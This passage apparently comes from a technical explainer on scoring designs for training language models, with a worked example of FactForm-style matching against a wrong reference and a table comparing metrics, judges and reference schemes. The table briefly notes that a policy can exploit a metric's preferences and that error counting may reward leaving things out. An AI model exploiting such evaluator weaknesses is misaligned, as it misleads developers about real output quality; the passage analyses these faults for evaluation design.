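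Trusting matches also limits the protection against wrong references. Suppose again that the key gives 500 jobs instead of 300, but the retrieved note has the right figure. Under FactForm's rules, the true answer doesn't match the key but still scores about 1 because the note supports it. The false answer also scores about 1 because it matches, unless the judge flags the false statement and cuts the score to about 0.25. Training would then not favor the false answer, but might not discourage it either. A developer who suspects that many references are wrong should check the matches against the facts too.

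The table compares the designs in this section.

| Design | Best suited to | Evidence needed | Fault removed | Fault kept or added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| QE metric | Translation between languages the metric knows well | The source | Penalty for differing from a reference; copied reference errors | The metric's own preferences, which a policy can exploit |
| Judge or reward model without a reference | Summaries and open-ended instructions | The source, or the model's own knowledge | The same as QE | Credit for plausible wrong answers; a hidden ceiling |
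| Metric or judge with source and reference | Translation, if references are good | Both texts | Some reference errors, if the source contradicts them | The reference can outweigh the source |
| Reference written by the judge | Questions that the judge usually answers correctly | The judge's own answer | Credit for wrong answers that the judge could have caught | The judge's mistakes become the answer key |
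| Reference adapted to each answer (RevisEval) | Open-ended writing | A capable reviser, and the source for facts | Most of the penalty for wording | Full marks for errors the reviser misses |
| Error counting | Tasks with many good answers and recognizable errors | The source and a list of things to check | Penalty for differing from a reference | Inconsistent counts; a possible incentive to leave things out |
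| Match first, then facts (FactForm) | Short factual questions | References and retrieved facts | Most rejections caused by incomplete references | Credit for answers that match a wrong reference |
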